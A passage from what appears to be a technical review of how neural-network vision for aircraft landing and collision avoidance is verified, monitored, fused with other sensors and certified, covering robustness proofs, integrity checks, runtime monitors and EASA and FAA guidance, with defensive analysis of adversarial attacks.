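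Proofs took a long time for such a small network, averaging about 80 seconds for small brightness changes, 315 seconds for noise of 0.05, and 1,887 seconds for noise of 0.1. The researchers allowed Marabou up to 6.25 hours per question and 80 hours per image. The noise and brightness results exclude the 48 images that exceeded the limit.

Larger limits include smaller ones, so a proof for a brightness change of 0.3 also covers 0.1 and 0.2, and a counterexample for noise of 0.05 is also one for 0.1. The researchers therefore searched for the boundary between the proved cases and the failures instead of testing every combination. This answered 59% of the questions about noise and brightness, and 62% of those about contrast, without running the verifier.

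The network also misclassified 14.7% of its test images without any disturbance. Robustness proofs don't cover these errors, because the proofs only show that a correct label stays correct when the image is disturbed.

### From keypoints to a guaranteed pose

A landing system needs a guarantee about the aircraft's pose. *Certifying Robustness of Learning-Based Keypoint Detection and Pose Estimation Methods* (Luo, Wei and colleagues, 2024) derives the allowable keypoint errors from the pose error that a system can tolerate. In its test case, a camera views a parked airplane from above, a network locates 23 points on the airplane, and a PnP solver uses them to calculate the airplane's pose relative to the camera.

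For small errors, the effect of the keypoints on the pose is roughly linear. The researchers used this to give each of the 46 keypoint coordinates its own error limit $e_j$, subject to

$$\sum_{j=1}^{46} |M_{ij}|\, e_j \le b_i$$

where $M_{ij}$ is the change in pose component $i$ per pixel of error in coordinate $j$, and $b_i$ is the tolerated error in that component. A verifier then checks that every keypoint stays within its own limits.

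They modeled the disturbances as blends of images. For a brightness change of two levels, they verified every possible mixture of the original image, a copy two levels brighter and a copy two levels darker. This describes real changes in light better than independent noise does, and it reduces the verifier's inputs from thousands of separate pixels to a few mixing weights.

With a tolerated pose error of 10 degrees about each axis, 4 meters in two directions and 20 meters in the third, 56% of the images could be certified for brightness changes of two levels, in an average of 223 seconds each. The rate was also 56% for contrast changes of 1%, at 176 seconds each. Allowing 50% more pose error raised the rates to 88.5% for brightness and 87.4% for contrast, and cut the times to 65 and 49 seconds.

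These rates are low partly because the formula uses absolute values, which prevent errors from cancelling. Suppose a pose component depends on the sum of two keypoint errors and can tolerate a total of 2 pixels. Separate limits would allow each keypoint an error of 1 pixel. Errors of 3 and $-2$ pixels would be harmless because they add up to 1, but the separate limits rule them out.

Luo and Liu (2026), in *From Decoupled to Coupled*, check all the keypoints together instead. Their software first calculates a set that includes every output the network could produce for the disturbed images. An optimization program then searches this set for keypoint errors that break the combined limit. If the search proves there are none, the image passes. The table compares the two methods for brightness changes of two levels and adds a test on 100 random disturbed versions of each image.

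| Tolerated pose error | Separate limits | Combined limit | No failure in random tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10°; 4, 4 and 20 m | 54.5% | 99.0% | 100% |
| 5°; 2, 2 and 10 m | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 2°; 0.8, 0.8 and 4 m | 0% | 63.7% | 100% |
| 1°; 0.4, 0.4 and 2 m | 0% | 7.2% | 88.6% |

The combined method took 66 to 72 seconds per image, about as long as the older method on the same computer. Results were similar for contrast changes of 1%, where the combined method certified 99.5% of images at the loosest tolerance and 8.2% at the strictest, taking about 50 seconds per image.

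The percentages count only images on which the undisturbed estimate was already good enough. At the strictest tolerance, that was 97 of 200 images, and the method certified 7 of them. Some of the other 90 may also stay within tolerance, because the calculated set of outputs is larger than the true one, so the program can find a violation that no real image would cause. For most of these 90, neither the proof nor the random tests show whether a disturbance could push the estimate out of tolerance.

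Objects overlapping the airplane were harder to certify against than changes in light. Luo and Liu pasted pictures of people and vehicles onto the images. With one overlapping object and the loosest tolerance, they certified 95.4% of cases in an average of 40 seconds. With four, the rate fell to 51.6% and the average time rose to 231 seconds. Four objects elsewhere in the picture lowered the rate only to 97.0%, which suggests that the network relied mostly on the airplane.

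Both methods approximate the step from keypoints to pose because PnP is nonlinear. Luo and colleagues therefore conclude only that a verified pose is robust "with high probability". They tested extreme keypoint errors within the separate limits, and about 0.1% of the combinations still caused a pose error above the loosest tolerance in the table.

A runway would be a harder case than the parked airplane. It has four corners instead of 23 keypoints, so each error has a larger effect, and the camera sees it at a shallow angle. The network in these tests also used images of only 64 by 64 pixels. If an image 1,920 pixels wide is shrunk to 64, each pixel spans 30 of the original pixels, and on approach an error of even two original pixels can matter.

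### Larger networks

Exact verification has to consider whether each ReLU neuron is on or off. If the verifier cannot determine the states of 20 neurons in advance, there are about a million combinations, and each additional neuron doubles that number. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) describes the required computation as exponential in the size of the network. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) puts the practical limit at a few thousand neurons and notes that the verifier needs full access to the weights, so an outside tester could not use it on a proprietary system.

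Methods that accept approximate bounds can exceed that limit. Luo and colleagues also verified a ResNet-18 version of their system, with about 12 million parameters and images of 256 by 256 pixels. When they allowed 50% more pose error than in the loosest row of the table, they certified 93.5% of images, taking 314 seconds per image. When the disturbance covered keypoints, they certified 94.0%, but the time rose to 1,572 seconds per image.

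But the disturbance in that test was limited to mixtures of the original image and four copies, each with one 3-by-3 block of random pixels. The size of the disturbance matters as much as the size of the network, and a large network can be verified only if few things can change in the image. Full-size runway detectors are harder to verify because they also choose among many overlapping boxes. Cohen and colleagues leave that step, and the widely used YOLO detectors, to future work.

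### Patches and camera movement

None of these proofs covers an adversarial patch, which can change pixels far beyond the certified noise limits. The tests with pasted objects and random blocks come closer, but they cover only mixtures of the copies that the researchers supplied. Mixing four copies equally, each with one object, produces an image with four faint objects. The guarantee does not cover an image in which all four objects are solid, or one with an optimized pattern in their place.

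Some defenses offer guarantees against patches, but Wang and colleagues note that one for object detectors, ObjectSeeker, fails when the attacker uses several patches or a large one. They also tested randomized smoothing, which runs a detector on many noisy copies of an image and combines the results. Its usual guarantee covers small changes spread over the whole image. An unoptimized patch of random pixels cut the smoothed detector's confidence from 0.91 to 0.46. Smoothing can also require thousands of detector runs per frame, or tens of thousands per second for ordinary video.

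Camera movement needs a different kind of proof, because a small turn can move a white runway edge onto pixels that were dark. As with haze, a noise limit large enough to include that change would be too loose to be useful. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (Durand, Gariel and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the geometry of a flat surface to calculate how each pixel changes as the camera moves.

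Their software samples a pixel's value at several camera angles and calculates how fast it can change in between. If the values at two angles are $v_1$ and $v_2$, and the value can change by at most $K$ per degree, then over a gap of $s$ degrees it can never exceed

$$\frac{v_1 + v_2}{2} + \frac{K s}{2}$$

If a pixel has values of 0.4 and 0.5 at two angles 0.1 degrees apart, and its value changes by at most 2 per degree, it cannot exceed 0.55 between those angles. A verifier can use such limits for every pixel.

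Durand and colleagues, who work at the aircraft maker Joby Aviation and the verification company Safe Intelligence, applied the method to a network that detects whether a runway is visible, and found that camera movement could cause it to make errors. The method suits runways because they are nearly flat, and it assumes that nothing blocks the view. Its formula holds for any scene when the camera only rotates, but not for buildings and trees beside the runway when the camera changes position.

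### Images nobody has verified

Each of these proofs applies to one original image and its disturbed versions. A proof for an image of Reykjavik in clear weather does not cover another airport, or even the next frame of the same approach. The TaxiNet proofs cover ranges of positions, but only for generated images.

A developer can fill part of the gap by testing a random sample of images. If 1,000 images all pass, then with 95% confidence at least 99.7% of images from the same source would pass too. This estimate does not apply to images of an unfamiliar airport or to an attacker's images.

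Verifying each camera image in flight would avoid sampling, but current methods are far too slow. The combined keypoint method took 66 seconds to verify one small image, and an airliner on approach would travel about 4.6 kilometers in that time.

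## Consistency checks and sensor fusion as defenses

Proving that one image is safe takes seconds or minutes, but an aircraft can check within a fraction of a second whether a network's output is plausible. Software can compare the runway corners with one another, the image with the training images, or the camera's position estimate with other instruments. These checks are meant to stop a wrong output before it reaches the controls, but they don't make the network itself less vulnerable.

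### RAIM for runway corners

Receiver Autonomous Integrity Monitoring (RAIM) comes from satellite navigation. As *Jackknife ARAIM* (2025) explains, a receiver with more satellites in view than it needs can check whether their distance measurements agree. If one satellite's clock is wrong, no position fits all the measurements. The 2025 paper by Valentin and colleagues applied this idea to runway corners, and *Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation* uses it in the following form:

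1. The network locates the corners and predicts an uncertainty for each.
2. The PnP solver finds the pose that fits the corners best.
3. The software calculates where the runway's real corners would appear from that pose.
4. It compares these positions with the network's and rejects the image if the mismatch exceeds a threshold.

If every corner has the same uncertainty $\sigma$ in both directions, the test is

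$$\|r\|^2 = \sum_{k=1}^{4} \frac{\left\|\hat{y}_k - \text{project}(\xi_k, \hat{\beta})\right\|^2}{\sigma^2}, \qquad \text{reject if } \|r\| > \tau$$

where $\hat{y}_k$ is the network's position for corner $k$, $\xi_k$ is the corner's real position, $\hat{\beta}$ is the estimated pose and $r$ is the residual.

Each corner has a horizontal and a vertical coordinate, so four corners give eight measurements. A full pose has six unknowns, which leaves two redundant measurements. If inertial instruments supply the orientation, only the three position coordinates are unknown, and five measurements are redundant.

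The threshold $\tau$ depends on how many false alarms the operator accepts. If the corner errors are normally distributed and two measurements are redundant, the probability of a false alarm is $e^{-\tau^2/2}$. Limiting false alarms to one in 100,000 images then requires $\tau = 4.8$, or about 5.6 with five redundant measurements. When $\sigma$ is 1 pixel, these values are in pixels.

Valentin and colleagues tested the residual on 1,261 LARD images. On unaltered images, it closely followed the theoretical distribution. They then simulated in every image the natural error described in the section on landing, a far runway end misplaced by 184 meters, and the residuals were clearly separate from the normal ones. This is good evidence that the check detects a large error in part of the runway, but they did not test smaller errors or an attack.

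The same network supplies the corners and the uncertainty used to judge them. A 10-pixel mismatch is far above the threshold if $\sigma$ is 1 pixel, but gives a residual of only 2.5 if $\sigma$ is 4 pixels. An attack that raised the predicted uncertainty could hide a mismatch. But raising $\sigma$ from 1 to 4 pixels would also quadruple the calculated bound on the position error, so the system might still be flagged as unusable.

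### Errors that look like a change of position

The residual only reveals errors that no change of pose could explain. For example, if a camera with a focal length of 3,000 pixels is 3,000 meters from a 3,000-meter runway and its orientation is known, one pixel sideways corresponds to one meter at the near end of the runway. If an attack moves all four corners 5 pixels to the right, the aircraft seems to be about 5 meters left of its true position, and the controller steers it 5 meters too far right. The residual stays small because a real sideways offset would move the corners in nearly the same way.

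The match is slightly imperfect because the far corners are twice as far away, so a real 5-meter offset would move them by only 2.5 pixels. When all four corners move by 5 pixels, the best fit is an offset of 6 meters with a residual of 3.2 pixels, well below the threshold of 5.6. If the far corners move half as far as the near ones, the residual is zero.

*Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation* states that, in general, the part of a fault that mimics a change of pose shifts the pose estimate without affecting the residual. Without further assumptions about the faults, no finite bound on the position error would be possible.

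The method therefore assumes that only a few corners are wrong at once. The remaining corners must be enough to determine the pose, so with $n$ keypoints and $m$ unknowns the number of faulty ones can be at most

$$n - \frac{m}{2}$$

With four corners and a full pose, that number is one. The researchers assume that each corner fails independently with a probability of 1 in 10,000. Two or more of the four would then fail together about 6 times in 100 million, which is rare enough to ignore.

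This assumption may be false under attack, because a single cause can move all four corners. The section on landing described edge lines that make a 45-meter runway look 40 meters wide. For the camera in this example, on a 3-degree path, the solver would place the aircraft about 400 meters too far away and 33 meters too high, with a residual of only 0.8 pixels. Fixing the orientation would reduce the distance error to about 110 meters and raise the residual to 3.3 pixels, but the image would still pass.

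Even an attacker who could move only one corner would weaken the guarantee. In the paper's example, half of the permitted risk of 1 in 100,000 covers faults. Since faults affect about 4 images in 10,000, the test may miss up to 1.25% of the worst faults. If an attacker causes such a fault in every image, the bound could fail in about 1.25% of images instead of 0.0005%.

### Protection levels

A protection level turns the test into a bound in meters. It answers how wrong the position could be if a fault has passed the test, at a chosen level of risk. The system compares this with the alert limit, the largest error the operation tolerates, and becomes unavailable if the protection level is higher. For each direction $j$, the bound is

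$$\text{PL}_j = g_j\,\bar{\lambda} + k\,\sigma_j$$

The slope $g_j$ is the largest position error that a fault can cause per unit of residual. The factor $\bar{\lambda}$ is the size of the largest fault, measured by its effect on the residual, that the test could miss with the permitted probability. The last term covers ordinary noise, where $\sigma_j$ is the standard deviation of the position and $k$ is about 4.6 in the example.

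The researchers calculated protection levels for a simulated runway 50 meters wide and 3 kilometers long, with a corner noise of 1 pixel. At 1 kilometer, the along-track protection level was over 400 meters with four keypoints, about 32 meters with 20, and below 26 meters with 30. The simulated camera was 150 meters up, nearly three times as high as it would be on a 3-degree approach path, which gave it an unusually good view of the runway's length.

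On a 3-degree path at 2 kilometers, knowing the orientation made a large difference:

| Direction | Full pose | Position only |
|---|---|---|
| Along the track | over 700 m | below 140 m |
| Sideways and height | 24–52 m | about 2.5 m sideways, 6 m in height |

If the camera alone has to estimate both position and orientation, it could barely guarantee that the aircraft was lined up with the runway, since the edge is 25 meters from the centerline. The position-only figures are much more useful, but they assume the orientation is known exactly. At this distance, a heading error of 0.1 degrees shifts the estimate sideways by 3.5 meters, which is more than the position-only protection level.

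More keypoints also let the test cover more simultaneous faults. Five are enough to cover two faults with a full pose. But all the keypoints come from the same image and the same network, whereas satellites have separate clocks and transmitters. If twenty keypoints shift together as they would if the aircraft had really moved, they produce no more residual than four would. An attacker would have to control more points, which is probably harder, but the drop from 400 to 32 meters does not measure how much harder.

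Satellite navigation also has years of records for estimating how often a satellite fails. No such records exist for neural-network keypoints, so the 1-in-10,000 failure rate is an assumption. The researchers leave measuring it and testing on real runway images to future work.

### Conformal prediction for runway boxes

Conformal prediction, which set the size of the taxiing shield's sets of possible states, avoids assumptions about the shape of the errors. *Domain-Aware Conformal Prediction for Trustworthy Spacecraft Pose Estimation under Sim-to-Real Shift* (2026) sets out the standard method. A developer runs the finished model on $n$ labeled images that it was not trained on and gives each result an error score. To allow a failure rate of $\alpha$, the developer sorts the scores and takes number

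$$\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

as the margin for new predictions. With 99 images and a failure rate of 10%, that is the 90th smallest score. A new image is equally likely to rank anywhere among the others, so its error stays within the margin at least 90% of the time.

Zouzou, Andéol and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP*, used this method to enlarge the boxes of two runway detectors because the original boxes often cut off part of the runway. The detectors had average precisions of 96.9 and 98.1 out of 100, but only 0.8 and 1.3 when a correct box also had to contain the entire runway. Enlarging the boxes raised these stricter scores to between 52.7 and 56.9.

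The researchers aimed for boxes that contained the whole runway at least 70% of the time and achieved 73.9% to 77.1%. They slightly exceeded the target because they took the cautious approach of dividing the permitted failure rate equally among the four edges. The average margin was 7 to 12 pixels per side. Fixed margins suit large boxes better than small ones. Adding 9 pixels to each side of a 14-by-5-pixel box around a distant runway would increase its area more than tenfold.

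A failure rate of up to 30% is far too high for landing, and a stricter target requires much more data. With four edges, the method needs at least $4/\alpha - 1$ calibration images, where $\alpha$ is the maximum failure rate. That is 3,999 images for one failure in 1,000 and 399,999 for one in 100,000.

The guarantee is also an average, so a 90% rate could mean complete success at nine airports and complete failure at a tenth. Like the taxiing shield, it does not cover an attacker's images. Zouzou and colleagues cite variants that allow for perturbations, but these cover only changes up to a stated size, as the formal guarantees for a single network do.

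### Monitors for unusual images

Other monitors look for signs that the network is operating outside the conditions it was built for. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, compared three of them on 2,212 synthetic LARD images of 79 runways:

- A flight-position monitor uses GPS and inertial data to check that the aircraft is inside the normal approach path.
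- An image-statistics monitor checks whether the brightness, color saturation, edges and overall complexity of the image are typical of the training data.
- An internal monitor checks whether values near the network's output resemble those from its correct detections.

The detector was wrong on 20.2% of the images, partly because the researchers required a high box overlap (an IoU of 0.7). In the table, the first two numeric columns are shares of all images, and the last is calculated from them.

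| Monitor | Errors caught | Correct results rejected | Error rate in accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 20.2% |
| Flight position | 4.6% | 15.9% | 19.6% |
| Image statistics | 4.1% | 15.0% | 19.9% |
| Internal values | 4.0% | 6.6% | 18.1% |
| All three | 9.7% | 31.1% | 17.7% |

Together the monitors caught about half of the errors, but they discarded 41% of all images. The error rate among the accepted images was 17.7%, only slightly below the 20.2% that random rejection would have left. The flight-position and image-statistics monitors were barely better than chance. Dario and colleagues chose simple monitors to illustrate their method, so better ones may be possible, but they conclude that the present versions reject too many good images to be suitable for safety-critical use.

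The image-statistics monitor was much more active on corrupted images. With the mildest sensor noise, it caught every error by rejecting 99.8% of all images, including nearly all of the two-thirds that the detector handled correctly. It was less sensitive to a corruption called frosted blur. When this blur was at medium strength, the detector failed on about 39% of images, and neither this monitor nor the internal one caught the errors on 27.5% of all images.

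None of these tests included an attack. The researchers classify adversarial examples as errors on images that otherwise resemble the training data. Changing each pixel by one brightness level or placing a small patch on the runway would hardly affect the image statistics. The internal monitor is more likely to detect an attack, since an attack may produce unusual values inside the network. But an attacker who knew how the monitor worked could try to keep those values normal, as in the adapted attacks on the drone-tracking defenses.

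### Checking the camera against other instruments

A runway marking can compromise every check based on the camera image, but it cannot affect a satellite signal or an accelerometer. Each instrument can expose different errors.

Inertial instruments are best at catching sudden jumps. If the position estimate moves 300 meters to a parallel runway between two frames, the accelerometers will not have measured any matching motion. They are worse at catching a slow change because their own errors build up. In the simplest case, an uncorrected acceleration error of 0.001 meters per second squared causes a position error of 1.8 meters after one minute and 180 meters after ten. A filter that uses the camera to correct this drift may accept a false shift that grows by 0.2 meters per second, which would reach 8 meters in the last 40 seconds of an approach.

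Satellite positions do not drift in this way. Software can compare them with the camera's estimate by dividing the difference by its expected spread:

$$T = \frac{|p_{\text{cam}} - p_{\text{sat}}|}{\sqrt{\sigma_{\text{cam}}^2 + \sigma_{\text{sat}}^2}}$$

Suppose both positions have a standard deviation of 1 meter and their errors are independent. A threshold of 6.2 meters would cause one false alarm per 100,000 comparisons, but the 5-meter shift in the earlier example would usually pass. Lowering the threshold to 4.2 meters would usually catch the shift, but would cause a false alarm about once in 370 comparisons. The satellite check is therefore much better at detecting a wrong runway than an offset of a few meters.

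A radio altimeter can expose some distance errors, but it gives no information about a sideways shift. In the narrowed-runway example, the estimated height was 33 meters too high, which the altimeter would reveal if the software knew the height of the terrain below.

Stored maps help the software interpret other measurements by providing the terrain height, the planned runway and the expected position of a taxiway's centerline. But a map cannot locate the aircraft by itself, and if the camera and satellite guidance use the same wrong runway coordinates, their results will agree even though the path is wrong.

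Radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) come closer to replacing the camera because they observe the scene themselves. *SoK* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026), a review of attacks on self-driving cars, reports that radar works well in fog and rain but has a lower resolution than cameras, while lidar gives precise distances. For landing, either could help measure distance, which is the camera's greatest weakness. A false threshold line would be much less effective against a sensor that measures shape, because paint alone does not change the shape of a surface.

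### Independence and voting

When two instruments disagree, the system knows that something is wrong but not which one to trust. A third instrument allows a vote. If each fails independently with probability $p$, at least two fail together with probability

$$3p^2 - 2p^3$$

For $p = 0.001$, this is about 3 in a million. If one failure in ten has a cause that affects all three instruments, the probability of a common failure is 100 in a million, over 30 times higher, and making each instrument better at resisting other faults would barely help.

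An attacker looks for such common causes of error. In a vote between a left camera, a right camera and a satellite receiver, one false marking can mislead both cameras. They then outvote the receiver, and the system discards the only correct position. Using a different network for each camera helps only partly because attacks can transfer between networks. A better design would first combine the cameras' outputs into one position estimate and give that estimate a single vote.

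The rule for combining sensors matters as much as the number of sensors. Suppose an attack makes a camera miss 90% of intruders, while radar independently misses 10%. An aircraft that reacts when either sensor detects an intruder misses 9% of them, while one that waits for both to agree misses 91%. Waiting for agreement would be better against phantom intruders, because an attacker would have to fool both sensors instead of one. In detect and avoid, missing a real aircraft is usually more dangerous than reacting to a phantom, so a detection by one sensor should probably be enough to start a response.

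### Evidence from fused perception in cars

Most experiments on sensor fusion under attack involve cars with cameras and lidar. In *COMMIT*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2024) calculated guarantees for four detectors in a driving simulator. The detectors had to find a car ahead when it turned by up to 30 degrees or its distance varied between 10 and 15 meters. The guarantees come from randomized smoothing and hold with 95% confidence.

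For each test, the table shows the share of its 62 scenes with a guaranteed result. "Found" means a confidence of at least 0.8, and "located" means a 3D IoU of at least 0.5.

| Detector | Sensors | Found, turning | Located, turning | Found, distance | Located, distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MonoCon | Camera | 75.8% | 0% | 27.4% | 0% |
| SECOND | Lidar | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| CLOCs | Both | 50.0% | 53.2% | 61.3% | 48.4% |
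| FocalsConv | Both | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

CLOCs was the only detector with guaranteed locations over the full ranges. FocalsConv also used both sensors, but it had no guaranteed result when the distance varied. Huang and colleagues suggest FocalsConv may depend too heavily on the camera. Adding a sensor therefore does not ensure robustness if data from one sensor can still mislead the network that combines them.

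The zeros are lower limits, so they do not always mean the detector failed. For turns of up to 20 degrees, for example, the lidar detector had guaranteed locations in every scene. The disturbances were ordinary movements of the other car, which change the camera image and lidar data consistently, so COMMIT does not show how well fusion resists a pattern that appears only in the camera image.

Other researchers have attacked fused systems. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) describes a 3D-printed object that evaded every fusion detector tested by misleading the camera and lidar together. It also cites an attack on lidar alone that compromised all eight perception systems tested, some of which used cameras too. Khan and colleagues found only a few studies of fused systems among the 48 they reviewed, and a lack of defenses that check whether the sensors agree.

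Such checks can also fail, because sensors can agree on an object that does not exist. Khan and Hasan (2026), in *Cross-Modal Phantom*, inserted matching false objects into stored camera and lidar data, and the detector accepted 85.5% of them across 400 scenes. The test was entirely digital and assumed that an attacker could produce the false data in both sensors, so it provides little evidence of how likely such an attack would be on a road. It also did not test false lidar data alone, so it does not show how much the agreement between sensors contributed to the result.

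A car's camera and lidar sense the same object, so one physical object can affect both. The same is true of a camera and radar used to detect intruder aircraft. A landing aircraft has an advantage because its satellite receiver, altimeter and inertial instruments do not use runway markings. An attacker would need different equipment and careful coordination to mislead all of them.

### When vision is the backup

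This advantage disappears if the other instruments are unavailable, which is when vision may be needed most. *Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation* presents vision as a complement to satellite navigation, particularly where satellite signals are blocked or degraded. Zhu and colleagues want to combine cameras and inertial instruments for landings without reliable satellite signals or the usual landing aids.

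An attacker could jam the satellite signal before trying to mislead the camera. Jamming removes the most useful independent estimate of position and makes the aircraft rely more on the camera. Sharifi and colleagues report that civilian GPS signals are unencrypted and that jamming tools are readily available. Spoofing, which replaces the real signal with a false one, could be worse because the receiver may keep reporting a plausible position. A spoofed position might agree with the camera's false one, though the attacker would have to control both.

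When GPS has been out for a long time, the camera's first position estimate is the hardest to check. If the inertial position has drifted by 180 meters, comparing the two can no longer rule out a camera error of similar size, and the inertial position is a poor basis for choosing between runways 300 meters apart. The flight-position monitor that Dario and colleagues tested would also lose its GPS input.

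A system could reduce this risk by checking the camera against satellite data for as long as the signal lasts, then relying on inertial instruments for a limited time. At 70 meters per second, the final 3 kilometers take about 43 seconds, so a good inertial system might cover the rest of an approach if jamming starts late. If the signal was missing before the approach, the aircraft would need another independent aid, such as an instrument landing system, although a vision system is less necessary at an airport with a working one.

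## Whether certification should require worst-case robustness

Independent instruments can catch many of a network's errors, so a regulator has to decide whether to require that the network withstand the worst disturbance in a defined set, or only that the aircraft stay safe when the network is wrong. Existing rules give limited help because they deal mostly with unintentional failures.

### Severity and permitted probability

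Certification starts from what would happen if a function failed. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) lists five classes of failure for large airplanes and five matching design assurance levels, which set how rigorously a developer must work. The table adds the customary limits on how often each class of failure may occur.

| Failure class | Typical consequence | Customary limit per flight hour | Assurance level |
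|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion | A |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 1 in 10 million | B |
| Major | Much smaller safety margins, possible injuries | 1 in 100,000 | C |
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 | D |
| No safety effect | None | No limit | E |

Limits on failure probability suit parts that break at random. Ordinary software doesn't fail that way, so engineers usually assign it no failure rate and control its design errors through reviews, tests and traceability. Nobody can trace a learned network's weights back to requirements, but a developer can measure how often the network is wrong. In Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning (2024), EASA therefore asks for performance measurements that give a conservative estimate of the probability of each failure. The agency concedes that connecting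 such statistics with safety analysis is difficult.

EASA also asks for a limit on the gap $G$ between a network's error on its training images and its error in service. One standard formula is

$$G < \sqrt{\frac{d \ln(2N/d) + \ln(1/\delta)}{N}}$$

where $N$ is the number of training images, $d$ measures the complexity of the model, and the limit holds with probability $1-\delta$. With a million images, a complexity of 100,000 and 99% confidence, the gap could be as large as 55 percentage points, which is useless for landing. EASA acknowledges that such limits are often too loose for large networks and accepts a large separate test set in the meantime. Both methods describe average performance.

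### Why an attacker has no failure rate

An average depends on which images the camera meets:

$$P_{\text{fail}} = \sum_x p(x)\,F(x)$$

Here $p(x)$ is the probability of image $x$ in normal operation, and $F(x)$ is 1 if the system fails on that image and 0 if it doesn't. An attacker changes $p$ but not $F$, by finding an image on which the system fails and presenting it on purpose. A failure that would occur by chance once in a billion images can then occur on every attacked approach.

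An engineer could treat attacks as one more cause of failure, with $r$ attempts per flight hour and a success probability $s$, which adds $r \times s$ to the total failure rate. If half of all attempts succeed, keeping a hazardous failure within its limit requires fewer than one attempt per 5 million flight hours. No record could show in advance that attempts will be that rare, and their rate wouldn't stay constant. Reported laser strikes in the United States rose by 80% between 2016 and 2023, and publishing a pattern that works could raise the attack rate much faster.

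Aviation has separate safety and security assessments. In a safety assessment, engineers estimate how often failures occur without an attack. In a security assessment, they work out what an attacker could reach, how much skill and equipment the attack would take, and which protections could hinder it. Both consider how severe the result would be, but only the safety assessment needs that failure rate.

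Safety and security assessments can both miss a physical adversarial example. The usual definition of a threat in airworthiness security covers unauthorized electronic access and forged data, but not physical attacks. A tampered camera feed fits that definition. A false threshold line painted on a runway involves neither electronic access nor a random fault, so the safety and security teams could each reasonably leave it to the other.

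### EASA's guidance and proposed rules

Issue 02 treats stability and robustness as separate objectives. To show stability, an applicant checks that the output tolerates fluctuations expected in service, such as sensor noise, throughout the network's permitted operating conditions. To show robustness, the applicant tests adverse conditions such as snow and fog, inputs from outside the permitted conditions, and "adversarial" cases. EASA calls any case adversarial if it does not come from the requirements but might disrupt the network, so a tester could devise one without using an optimization algorithm.

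EASA also suggests using optimization tools to imitate an attacker and then retraining the network on the inputs the tools find, which is a form of adversarial training. It warns elsewhere in the paper that going back to improve a model can invalidate the test set, so the applicant may need a new one.

EASA sets no perturbation size or pass mark for these tests. Applicants define their own acceptable levels, which depend on the use. The agency calls formal methods promising but notes that they appear limited to local evaluations. In Issue 02, EASA thus asks for adversarial testing but not a worst-case guarantee.

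The concept paper is guidance, but EASA has applied its first two AI concept papers to certification projects through special conditions, which are requirements for a particular design. EASA released a proposed Issue 03 in June 2026, with comments due by August 12 (EASA, 2026). It adds guidance on advanced automation, including operations with no person present, where nobody on board could notice a wrong position and take over.

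EASA published its first proposal for formal rules, NPA 2025-07, in November 2025. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* lists technical robustness among the elements the proposal addresses. Comments closed in March 2026. In September, Ryan (2026) reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that the agency had not yet published its responses, and that a second proposal would apply the general framework to individual areas of aviation.

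EASA wrote the proposal in response to a part of the EU's AI Act that includes Article 15, on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Article 15 calls for measures against adversarial examples where appropriate. Those measures could include anything from a mathematical proof of robustness to a lock on the equipment bay.

### The joint standard and the FAA's roadmap

Industry and regulators are writing a common standard for learned components, called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation of the seventh draft, describes a first issue limited to networks that learn from labeled data, do not change in service, and need assurance level C at most. It places information security out of scope and mentions no tests with adversarial inputs. The committee treats machine learning safety as a matter of meeting agreed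 performance thresholds, which suits measured averages better than worst cases.

The first ballot drew about 1,800 comments. The committee had aimed to publish in June 2026, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* page lists the standard as a draft with a target date of December 31, 2026. A separate report on information security is also a draft with the same target date.

The FAA's roadmap sets no requirements and contains no adversarial test. It calls for extensive stress testing of learned components and for research into their unexpected behavior. For now, the FAA and each applicant agree on criteria in project-specific papers. The FAA planned to start publishing positions on particular uses in early 2026 but set no date for broader advisory circulars.

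The FAA wants to gain experience where the consequences of failure are smaller. It suggests that level D may be enough for a system that could make a small drone lose control. This is a sensible approach to accidents, but small drones are also the aircraft that researchers have successfully attacked in flight.

Cooperation between the FAA and EASA has not settled whether certification should require worst-case robustness. *FAA, EASA To Streamline Advanced Aviation Approvals* (Ryan, 2026) describes an agreement to harmonize approvals of new technology but mentions no robustness criteria. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), the final report of a US research project, still describes uncertainty about how to certify such systems with confidence.

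### The case for a worst-case requirement

Averages can hide a serious weakness, as with the overhead-image classifiers that tolerated random fog but not optimized fog. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* argues that statistical testing alone cannot meet EASA's objectives, because no finite test set can establish correct behavior over every possible input.

The case for requiring worst-case robustness is stronger when many aircraft run the same software. Suppose 500 aircraft with the same landing network each fly 10 hours a day, and a hazardous failure occurs once in 10 million flight hours. The fleet would have one failure about every five and a half years. But if an attacker discovers an input that triggers the failure, the network could fail on several aircraft at one airport in an afternoon. The rate per flight hour doesn't capture this risk because it doesn't show whether failures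 would be spread out or clustered.

### The case against

The usual worst-case requirement limits the change to each pixel, which has little to do with flight hazards. Ordinary haze changes a runway's pixels far more than the noise covered by guarantees for runway detectors. The strongest proofs are also for small images or narrowly defined disturbances, so a strict rule might exclude every useful network.

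Making a network robust can also cost accuracy on ordinary images. Suppose robust training raises the share of intruders that a detector misses in normal flight from 1% to 2%, and lowers the share it misses under attack from 90% to 30%. If a fraction $a$ of encounters involves an attack, the training reduces the total number of misses only if

$$0.60\,a > 0.01\,(1-a)$$

which means that more than 1.6% of encounters, or about one in 61, would have to be attacks. At any lower rate, the requirement would cause more misses than it prevented. The conclusion depends on the size of the accuracy loss, so a regulator would need that figure for each network.

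The remaining argument is that passengers need a safe aircraft, whether or not each of its components is robust. If independent instruments can catch any dangerous output, it may be unnecessary to prove that the network never produces one.

### The dispute over norm-bounded guarantees

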